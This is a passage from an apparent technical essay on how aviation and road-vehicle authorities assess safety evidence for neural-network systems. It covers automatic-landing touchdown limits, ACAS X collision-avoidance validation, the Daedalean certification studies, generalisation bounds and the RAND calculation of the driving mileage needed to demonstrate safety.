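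The bad pictures in that evaluation were mostly crops in which an earlier network had wrongly detected a runway. A detector can reject a picture of a field more easily than a picture of a real runway with glare that the network will misread. A detector based on the network's uncertainty will also accept any picture that the network misreads with high confidence.

High-dimensional inputs make this hard to fix. A TaxiNet picture has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, and no data set could come close to filling a space that large. Almost every new picture is far from every old one, so raw distance cannot separate harmless novelty from the dangerous kind. The detector has to reduce each picture to a few features or a single score, and it will miss anything unusual that the reduction discards. Listing parameters in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because some, such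 as the possible surroundings of a runway, are hard to define explicitly, as Balduzzi and colleagues note.

A detector that checks one picture at a time also misses changes in frequency. In the earlier example, moving the fleet to a west-facing runway made low sun over wet tarmac, and therefore exits, a hundred times more common. If the test data included such pictures, the detector would not flag the new ones. To catch the change, the operator has to record the conditions of each approach and compare their frequencies with those in the claim. Three wet, low-sun approaches in the first 600 would be enough to signal a change, because at the old rate of one in 20,000 the chance of seeing that many is less than one in 200,000.

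## Automatic landing and collision avoidance, where simulated trajectories were accepted

Aviation authorities have worked with simulated flight paths for more than half a century. FAA (1971) guidance on automatic landing included a wind model for simulated approaches, which gave the probability of each mean wind speed and made turbulence proportional to that speed. A developer can simulate landings in winds drawn from such a model and use the results to make a statistical claim about where and how hard the wheels touch down. Like the corridor claim, this claim is about a closed loop, but the controller is a conventional autopilot.

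### Where the wheels may touch

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities, per landing, for five kinds of bad touchdown:

| Event | Average risk | Limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outboard wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
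| Landing loads above the structural limit load | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The average risk applies when wind, weight, balance, the radio guidance signal and the other variables all vary as they would in service. For the limit risk, the applicant holds one variable at its worst value while the rest vary, and the allowed probability is ten times higher. For wind, EASA instead adjusts the average figure by the probability of the reported wind.

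The limit risk guards against a weakness of the corridor claim, which averages over all conditions. For example, the earlier network always fails in low sun over a wet runway. If an assessor holds the sun at its worst angle and the runway is wet on one approach in ten, the network fails on one approach in ten, which is 10,000 times the usual limit risk. Thirty runs would then have a 96% chance of exposing the fault. The method works only if somebody has included the sun's angle in the list of variables.

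The American criteria for landing in very low visibility used to be in AC 120-28D (FAA, 1999), which the FAA has since replaced. The equipment criteria are now in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, where the probabilities for normal operation match EASA's average risks. For satellite-based guidance with an undetected fault, the FAA also sets limits of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ for a wing tip strike. The applicant has to assume the fault is present and can't reduce the calculated risk by arguing that such faults are rare. The applicant also can't take credit for how seldom crews use the system. If pilots landed automatically on one flight in a hundred, each automatic landing would still have to meet the full limit.

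These limits leave some room before an accident. The FAA points out that wheels 70 feet from the centreline of a 150-foot runway are still five feet from its edge. This is probably part of why a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limits is acceptable, even though the FAA's severity table allows a catastrophe only about once in a billion flight hours.

### Three million landings, or a hundred

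No test programme could measure such rates directly. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence would take three million landings without a bad touchdown, and EASA notes that applicants have typically flown about 100. On their own, 100 clean landings show only that the failure rate is below 3%, at the same confidence. The probability therefore comes from the simulation, and the flights are used to validate that simulation.

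Fitting a curve to the 100 landings would not establish a one-in-a-million risk either. If sideways errors followed a bell curve, the one-in-a-million limit would lie 4.9 standard deviations from the centre. With so few landings, the true standard deviation could easily be 14% larger than the estimate, and the true risk of exceeding that limit would then be 18 in a million.

Comparing whole flights with the simulation is much more informative than counting bad touchdowns. For landings at high-elevation airports, the FAA wants the applicant to compare the recorded approach, flare and touchdown with simulated results at the same elevation. If the simulator misrepresents the aircraft's response to gusts, the error should appear in many windy landings, including those that end safely.

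Both authorities allow some extrapolation. EASA wants test flights in the strongest steady wind used in the simulation. If that wind does not occur during testing, it may accept four landings at no less than 80% of it, provided that the autopilot still has control authority in reserve and the simulation matches the flights. Test landings at an elevation of 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but simulation cannot be used to extend approval in this way at 11,000 feet or above. Such extrapolation is reasonable for a conventional autopilot, whose designers know how wind and thinner air affect the aircraft. It would be much harder to justify for a neural network, which might cope with 80% of the worst glare and fail abruptly at 90%.

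Some pilots land by following symbols on a head-up display, and they have to meet the same touchdown limits. For a new system of this kind, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots of varied experience. A thousand landings without a failure would show, by count alone, only that the failure rate is below about one in 334, so here too most of the support for one in a million has to come from knowledge of the aircraft and its guidance.

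All these figures describe working equipment. The FAA assesses malfunctions separately, so a good touchdown record cannot compensate for unreliable equipment. The agency requires any malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe go-around to be extremely improbable, unless the system detects it and warns the pilot in time. For "fail-operational" systems, which can complete the landing after a single failure, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires total loss of the system during the last part of the descent to be extremely remote.

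### Judging a system by the collisions that remain

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article, the US Congress made the system compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, and all large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it. TCAS II follows fixed rules, while its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft.

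Real collisions are too rare to compare such systems, so analysts count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They then calculate

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

A ratio of 5% means the system removes 95% of the risk. The near collisions that remain include those it fails to prevent and those it causes, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely.

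Kuchar (2005) describes the evaluation process that the international community considered necessary to certify collision avoidance on unmanned aircraft. Analysts model the encounters that occur in the airspace, simulate the system in millions of them and study the effects of equipment failures. In the United States, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built a model of encounters in which air traffic control would probably have intervened. For version 7.1 of TCAS II, the laboratory drew 500,000 encounters from this model and simulated them with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.

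EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes the largest published European test in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It gathered 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. Where the data recorded a TCAS instruction, analysts removed its effect so that the model would describe how aircraft move without such instructions. They tabulated features such as miss distances and changes of course, then drew new encounters at random from the tables. For the safety tests, they set every horizontal miss distance below 500 feet, so that only vertical separation could prevent a near collision.

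The nine million simulated encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours. Analysts could cover so many hours because they simulated only the minute or so around each encounter, omitting the flying where the system has nothing to do. But only 22,876 real encounters contributed to the safety model, or about one for every 400 simulated. Simulating more encounters would be unlikely to reveal a kind that was missing from the real ones.

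Without either system, the simulated encounters contained 3,835 near collisions, weighted by how common each type of encounter is. TCAS II left 4.9% of these and ACAS Xa between 3.7% and 4.2%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. These figures assume perfect sensor data and pilots who follow every instruction. When both aircraft carried a system, near collisions fell to less than 0.2% of the original total with either system. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS II, and pilots may start to ignore alarms if many are needless.

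ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, a result with more than 99% confidence. It also missed one of the criteria that European planners had labelled absolute. This criterion required an instruction to change or limit the climb or descent in at least 95% of very close encounters. Of 86 such encounters in the radar data, ACAS Xa gave no such instruction in 13 and TCAS II gave none in two. Working groups from RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write avionics standards, judged these shortfalls acceptable in exchange for fewer alarms and a lower overall collision risk.

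### What the encounters leave out

After a near miss between two airliners over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, investigators studied a fault in TCAS II version 7.0. If two aircraft were climbing or descending together and one pilot did not follow the system's instructions, it often failed to reverse the other aircraft's instruction in time. Version 7.1 corrected this. EUROCONTROL says the fault exceeded the tolerable rate for catastrophic events, and that Europe's previous encounter model did not adequately account for such encounters.

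The simulated pilots are another weak point. EUROCONTROL's standard pilot starts to respond after five seconds, accelerates at 0.25 g and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. In a separate test, one of the two pilots ignored every instruction. Real pilots' behaviour depends on the situation. Londner and Moss warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk where pilots are least likely to respond. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have paid too little attention to sensor errors and variation between pilots.

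EUROCONTROL did not simulate encounters between three or more aircraft because it had too few recorded examples to build a reliable model. It tested ACAS Xa's decision logic on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but engineers had tested the part that tracks other aircraft on only tens of thousands. Two recent tracking bugs in TCAS II equipment went undetected despite careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its service life.

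EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) proposed letting airlines use ACAS Xa voluntarily, since it had been validated for European airspace. FlightGlobal reported that the change in European law would take effect on 10 March 2025. The test was a comparison with an accepted system, TCAS II version 7.1, and EASA's draft regulation describes ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to it in Europe. A corridor developer might similarly compare the network with a conventional autopilot on the same simulated approaches, but the result would still depend on how realistic the images were.

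One large simulation study can cover equipment from many manufacturers because the RTCA and EUROCAE standards specify the decision logic and the tests that an implementation must pass. EUROCONTROL, for instance, wrote the ACAS Xa logic in two programming languages and checked both versions against the tests. Manufacturers have more freedom in how they track other aircraft, so they must demonstrate that part themselves. The standards also change with experience. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) corrected problems found in the first implementations.

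### Replacing the table with a neural network

The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, which can be a problem for aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores for each possible instruction. This cut storage by a factor of 1,000, with comparable performance in simulation. But a network that agrees with the table at the checked points may still give a bad instruction between them. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) therefore calls for verification even when the network appears to represent the table well.

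The verification program Reluplex proved several properties of networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS Xu. One was that the network always issues an alert when another aircraft is directly ahead. Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, but only at a single moment, so it doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart after following a series of instructions.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) extended the proof to the closed loop for two simplified, open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. The proof rules out near collisions if the aircraft obey the assumed limits on their motion. The result depends heavily on those limits, because if the other aircraft can manoeuvre freely enough, some sequence of manoeuvres will cause a collision, and a worst-case proof then fails however unlikely that sequence is.

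Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, kept the worst-case treatment of the network but assigned probabilities to the aircraft's movements. They divided the possible situations into small cells, defined by the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, and the previous instruction. For each cell, a verification program found every instruction the network might give anywhere inside it. They then calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near collision, P(c), from each cell c:

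P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)

A(c) is the set of instructions the network might give in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ is the set of cells the aircraft might then enter. Cells that contain a near collision have P = 1. The calculation always uses the worst instruction and the worst next cell, so it can overstate the risk but not understate it, as long as the assumed accelerations are right.

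At first, these worst cases accumulated until the bound was useless. In a simplified version of the problem with 340,000 cells, the upper bound on the probability of a near collision was 1. Splitting the cells where the outcome was most sensitive raised the number of cells to 12 million and lowered the bound to 0.0268. For the full problem, ten days of computing gave a bound of 0.0605 for the worst starting situation 40 seconds before the aircraft would come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

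The bound of 0.0605 holds for every starting situation in the model and needs no confidence level because it doesn't come from a sample. It is not comparable to the 4% risk ratio of ACAS Xa, which averages over encounters and compares results with and without the system. An official would need to know how often encounters occur to convert the bound into a rate per flight hour.

The bound also depends on assumed aircraft behaviour instead of radar data. Katz and colleagues assume that each second the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards at an eighth of gravity, accelerate downwards at the same rate, or not accelerate. Ten seconds of steady upward acceleration, enough to start a climb of about 2,400 feet a minute, would then have a probability of 1 in 59,049. A real pilot starting such a climb would accelerate upwards for several seconds in a row, so the model probably makes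 some ordinary manoeuvres far too rare. However, the assumption about the aircraft carrying the system is pessimistic, since that aircraft accelerates against the system's instructions 20% of the time.

None of this work amounts to certification. Katz and colleagues studied networks only loosely inspired by ACAS X, and they describe neural networks as difficult to certify. The ACAS Xa logic that European law allows uses a numeric table. Published research does not establish whether any authority has certified a neural network to replace such a table.

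### What the corridor network lacks

The corridor developer can reuse much of the evidence behind automatic landing, because the same physics and wind models apply whether an autopilot or a neural network steers the aircraft. But a conventional landing system follows radio signals, and the FAA provides or accepts models of their errors, including some faults. The neural network relies on camera images, and nobody has a comparable model of how rain, glare and unfamiliar ground change those images, or of how often each combination of conditions occurs.

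The collision avoidance networks have a much more limited task. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network takes four numbers and scores nine instructions. Engineers can also compare the network's answer with the original table's, at least at the points the table contains. For the corridor, no table gives the correct steering command for every picture, and Katz and colleagues' method would not scale to images anyway.

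Earlier systems also worked alongside other safeguards. A pilot monitoring an automatic landing can often abandon it, and TCAS acts only after air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. A last defence is valuable even if 4% of near collisions remain, but a primary controller that failed in 4% of dangerous situations would need another safeguard. A corridor network flying without a pilot cannot rely on one to intervene, although its developer could add an independent monitor.

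Authorities accepted simulated trajectories but did not treat them as a reason to waive the software's normal development requirements. For a conventional autopilot, simulation only has to show that the written control laws work in the expected weather. A neural network has no written control laws, so its simulated approaches would also have to replace the missing design evidence, and the precedents give officials little reason to accept that substitution.

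## Neural networks in aircraft and the Daedalean studies with EASA and the FAA

The closest real counterpart to the corridor network is a landing system built by Daedalean, a Swiss company. Between 2019 and 2021, Daedalean studied its own networks in three joint projects, two with EASA and one with the FAA. The projects explored what certification would require, but none was an application for a certificate. EASA drew on the results for its later guidance on machine learning.

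### Three studies and two flights

In the 2020 study, EASA and Daedalean used the landing system to examine how existing aviation standards apply to neural networks and where they fall short. They also designed a development process for learned components. According to Aviation Today (2021), the study's baseline finding was that neural networks were technically feasible in safety-critical avionics.

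The 2021 study used a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues looked closely at what happens when engineers move a trained network from the computers that trained it to the one on board. They also considered how far people can explain a network's outputs and how a safety assessment should include the network. In January 2024 they added a previously confidential Daedalean appendix on whether graphics processors can comply with European guidance for airborne hardware.

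The FAA study applied the new process to the landing system and flight-tested it. The report by Balduzzi and colleagues is dated November 2021, and the FAA released it in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). The system gives guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, and its networks measure the runway but don't steer the aircraft. This makes them easier to assess than the corridor network, because a person can mark the true edges of a runway on a photograph but can't mark the correct steering command.

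On 31 March 2021 a pilot flew the system over Florida in a Cessna 182, with two FAA staff on board. On the first flight, the pilot made four approaches at Vero Beach to a runway the network had not been trained on. The system performed well on two. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance because its estimated uncertainty was very high. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

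The second flight began before sunset. The system coped with severe glare at another unfamiliar runway, but the FAA's pilots noted that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. The detector for unfamiliar pictures was unfinished, and the team had switched it off.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Their findings are useful engineering evidence, but eighteen approaches are too few to establish a failure rate with much precision. Even if all eighteen had succeeded, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of approaches.

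### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left arm from the aircraft to its components, the engineers build the components at the bottom, and checks against the requirements run up the right arm. A learned component needs two descents, one to train a model and one to build the trained model into the aircraft, so the V becomes a W. The steps are:

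1. **Requirements.** The team writes ordinary software requirements, such as running the network in under five milliseconds, and data requirements, such as recognising runways in pictures within a stated range of brightness.
2. **Data management.** The team collects and labels pictures and divides them into training, validation and test sets. For the landing system it labelled more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports by hand, at about 20 seconds each, and generated 30,000 synthetic ones.
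3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team fixes the error measures, their targets, the candidate designs and the training software.
4. **Model training.** The team trains a model, checks it on the validation set, adjusts it and repeats. In the example that Balduzzi and colleagues give, the first model memorised its training data, the second was too crude, and the fourth met its target.
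5. **Learning process verification.** At the middle peak of the W, the team runs the chosen model on the test set, which it has kept away from the designers, and studies the worst errors.
6. **Model implementation.** Engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, often by rounding or removing some of its weights.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** Because conversion can change the model's behaviour, the team tests the converted version again, along with its speed, its memory use and its fit with the surrounding software.
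8. **Independent data and learning verification.** The team confirms that nobody trained on the test set and that the data match the requirements.

The component then returns to the ordinary V-shaped development process for system-level checks. The steps specific to learning make up EASA's learning assurance, and Balduzzi and colleagues compared them, objective by objective, with DO-178C. Configuration management and quality assurance carry over directly. For the rest, the developer adds evidence about the data and the model, and gives the authority a plan for meeting the learning objectives.

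Testers of critical software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but this measure loses its value for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single picture can achieve 100% coverage.

The FAA study did not carry out the whole process because the team never assembled a labelled test set, citing cost, time and the system's early stage. The team instead used the validation set, which the designers had already used to choose between models. Step 5 therefore demonstrated the method without its main safeguard.

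Even so, the network was much less accurate on validation pictures of runways left out of training. In example figures from partway through the work, its median error in the vertical position of the runway's vanishing point was 16.8 pixels on these runways, compared with 1.6 on familiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues inferred that the network had memorised features of the training runways, and said it needed further development.

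### From measured errors to unseen pictures

The W-shaped process is meant to support one mathematical statement, called a generalisation bound:

P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the pictures in the developer's data set, and E_out is the average error on all the pictures the system could receive, weighted by how often each occurs. Under the bound, the two differ by less than ε unless the developer drew a misleading data set, which happens with probability below δ. As in Pai's work, ε is a limit on this difference, not a failure rate.

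There are two ways to get such a bound. The classical one starts from the training data and the complexity of the model. A model from a family that can fit almost anything may have memorised its examples, so the bound allows a wide gap. Ignoring constants, the gap grows like √(d/n), where d measures the family's complexity and n is the number of examples. If d is a million and n is 200,000 pictures, the formula allows an error rate of more than 200%. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous, because it is true of any network, however bad.

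Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples but often do well on new data. Researchers have found tighter bounds that use more information about the trained network, but these are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on a standard collection of photographs, where the measured accuracy was 65%.

They therefore took the other route and based the bound on evaluation data, which requires no theory of why the network works. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true mean lies within

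√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

of the measured mean. With δ at 10⁻⁸, a one in 100 million chance of a bad test set, the inverse error function erf⁻¹ is about 4.05. They assumed that σ is below 5 and that n is a million, which gives a margin of 0.029. For the results below they lowered δ slightly, so that the chance of any of the twelve ranges being wrong is at most one in ten million.

| Runway quantity | Measured mean error | Range for true mean | Measured standard deviation | Range for true standard deviation |
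|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Distance to threshold in picture | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

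These numbers have no units because Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation the network predicted for it. A standard deviation below 1 for these normalized errors means the errors were generally smaller than predicted.

Balduzzi and colleagues did not have a test set of a million pictures. They assumed, "optimistically" in their own word, that one would give the same results as the validation set, which had about 12,000 pictures at most. With that many, the margin around each mean would be nine times wider, or 0.26, and correlation between successive frames would widen it further. A δ of 10⁻⁸ protects against an unlucky draw of the test set, so it is odd to choose such a strict value when no test set was drawn.

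### Where the normal curve stops fitting

The calculation also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Balduzzi and colleagues checked this by plotting the observed errors against a normal curve. The fit was good in the middle of the range, and most departures from the curve were at the extremes. They considered the evidence for normality strong.

The fit is probably good enough for estimating a mean, because the average of many independent errors is close to normal however the individual errors are distributed. But landings go wrong because of extreme errors, where the fit is worst.

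If the horizontal errors followed a normal curve with the least favourable values in the table, a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739, an error of more than five predicted standard deviations would occur about once in nine billion pictures. But if one picture in a thousand were much harder than the network predicts, and errors on those pictures had a standard deviation of 5, errors that large would occur about once in 3,000 pictures, or once every eight minutes at six pictures a second. The overall standard deviation would rise only from 0.57 to 0.59, still well inside the guaranteed range.

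A real test of a million pictures would contain about 300 of these errors, so they would be easy to find by counting. An official shown a table of means and standard deviations should therefore also ask for the number of large errors.

The network's predicted uncertainty needs its own check. If it is correct and the errors are normally distributed, 68% of errors should fall within one predicted standard deviation. In the same example figures from partway through the work, between 73% and 88% did so on familiar real runways, so the network slightly overestimated its uncertainty there. On runways left out of training, the share fell to 22%, 23% and 27% for three of the six quantities. The network was overconfident on the pictures it handled worst, so the Kalman filter would give them too much weight.

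Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would cover only single pictures, and the corridor developer would still have to test whole approaches.

### The same network at level C and level A

Balduzzi and colleagues assessed two uses of the landing system. In one, it advises a pilot who can see the runway in daylight. In the other, it feeds the autopilot of an aircraft that lands itself. They assigned these assurance levels, where A is the most demanding:

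| Function | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the runway | D | D |
| Guiding the aircraft to it | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

If guidance disappears without warning, the pilot notices and lands by eye, so the failure is minor. On the autonomous aircraft the same failure is hazardous, and only an independent cross-check could keep wrong guidance from being catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues included the autonomous case only as an example and placed it outside the scope of their study.

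With an attentive pilot in clear weather, the corridor network might need level C, which EASA is prepared to consider. Without a pilot, it would need level A, which EASA initially excludes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the assurance level merely because the learned component is part of a larger conventional system.

### What binds an authority

A developer who followed the W-shaped process exactly would not be entitled to a certificate. Cima and colleagues state that their report is not binding advice and creates no expectation of future approval. The FAA study carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy". EASA's 2024 concept paper includes Daedalean's landing system as a worked example, and applicants can use the paper to prepare their case until formal rules exist, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

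In the meantime, EASA can write the concept paper's objectives into the conditions for an individual project. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was already doing so for several manufacturers. One objective is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, so the difficulties with the landing system's table would reappear in a real application.

The formal rules are still proposals and bind no one until the European Commission adopts them. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the rulemaking, divides the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and two sets of changes to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. The framework is also aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published it for consultation as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains the proposed limits on criticality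 and on learning in service. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to the existing aviation rules.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. These conditions would rule out the pilotless corridor network whatever its failure rate. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approval before 2035 even for systems whose decisions a human can override.

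The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, uses the same W-shaped process. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022, but by 2025 the expected date had moved to mid-2026. The first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee members could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B.

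The FAA settles new questions through "issue papers", which record how a particular project will show compliance, rather than writing general guidance first. In its 2024 AI roadmap, it favours starting with low-risk uses and with models that stay fixed after training.

EASA's main concern about the joint standard was that it would arrive too late for the European rules. The FAA objected that the standard concentrates on how developers build a network at the expense of the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA wants applicants to measure in the deployed model, including its expected error, a statistical level of confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

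I think the FAA has the stronger argument about learned controllers. A careful process can still produce a network that misreads glare, and only measurement will show how often that happens. The FAA's list also gives the corridor developer an obvious place to put a coverage statement. But a measurement is only as reliable as its test set, and much of the W-shaped process exists to protect the test set, so an official needs both the process and the measurement.

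### What has been approved

In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean, until then an independent civil avionics company. The sale closed in December for 180 million Swiss francs, or about $225 million. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would now give priority to uncrewed aircraft. According to ASDNews (2025), civil work continues, while the merger speeds up military uses such as navigation without satellite signals and guidance for interceptors.

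Daedalean had been working with the American avionics maker Avidyne on PilotEye, a cockpit product that uses cameras and neural networks to detect other aircraft. Around the time of the sale, Vertical still described Daedalean's traffic-detection and landing systems as under development.

The clearest case of an authority accepting a neural network involves a much more modest task, recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, built this function with a compact network that replaces an algorithm needing far more computation. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how Collins could show compliance for this network, and that the method applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

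The function has assurance level D, the lowest that carries any development objectives, because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training procedure, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA did not relax the usual requirements on the grounds that the network was only a software sub-component.

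An approved issue paper is an agreement about method and does not by itself certify any equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no higher-level approval, although they expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The Collins network is also an easier case technically. Like the collision avoidance networks, it has an existing algorithm for comparison and a pilot between its recommendation and the aircraft's next state, both of which the pilotless corridor network lacks.

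## Road vehicles, from hazard standards to fleet mileage

Cars that rely on neural networks already carry passengers without a driver, so officials have far more evidence about them than about any neural network in an aircraft. Failure rates on the road are also easier to measure because they are higher. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which at 25 miles an hour is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 270 times the rate the FAA permits for a single catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft.

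### Four standards for one missed pedestrian

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a loose connector that keeps a driverless car's camera from detecting a pedestrian. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. At ASIL D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software, so a claim about a neural network's error rate cannot be used in this calculation.

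ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from foreseeable misuse or from a design that works as specified but isn't good enough. It applies, for example, when every part works as designed but the network fails to recognise a person in dark clothing. Developers analyse and reduce the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then need statistics to argue that the ones they don't know about are rare enough.

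An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to set the validation target. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of harm, A, and works back to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, R:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm)

For example, suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for a shadow, and its developer will tolerate one serious injury from this cause in 100 million hours. If another car is following closely 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in one case in ten, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, the first car can brake for shadows at most once in 100,000 hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a false alarm, whereas counting injuries would take 300 million hours. This thousandfold reduction depends on the three probabilities, which must hold at the moments when the car brakes for a shadow. If most of the shadows lie under bridges on crowded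 motorways, another car will be following closely at those moments much more than 10% of the time.

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of A to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification that extends the two older standards to trained machine learning models in cars, doesn't set an error rate either. The developer turns the vehicle's safety requirements into properties that a tester can measure on the model, shows that the data suit the intended use, and argues that the remaining errors are acceptable. Pai's derivation for the No Entry sign detector is an example of this kind of work.

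UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The developer has to state the assumptions behind any probabilistic claim in the case and keep checking them in service. If the case assumes that the car brakes for shadows at most once in 100,000 hours, the developer has to track how often the fleet does so. UL 4600 sets no maximum failure rate, so two developers could comply with different rates.

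### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has the best-known calculation of how much driving is needed to support a safety claim. It applies the zero-failure rule to miles instead of approaches. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

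That is the least demanding version of the test, since any death lengthens it. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would mean driving 8.8 billion miles and observing 96 deaths. If a fleet's true rate were 20% below the human one, a developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that the fleet is safer. Tests based on less severe outcomes require far less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure test takes only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

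*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar calculations use the normal curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11 billion, because that much driving would include about a hundred deaths. But the error is large for a very safe fleet. If the true fatality rate were 80% below the human one, the normal approximation would give 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed with no deaths at all. An exact calculation gives about 578 million.

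### What 271 million driverless miles show

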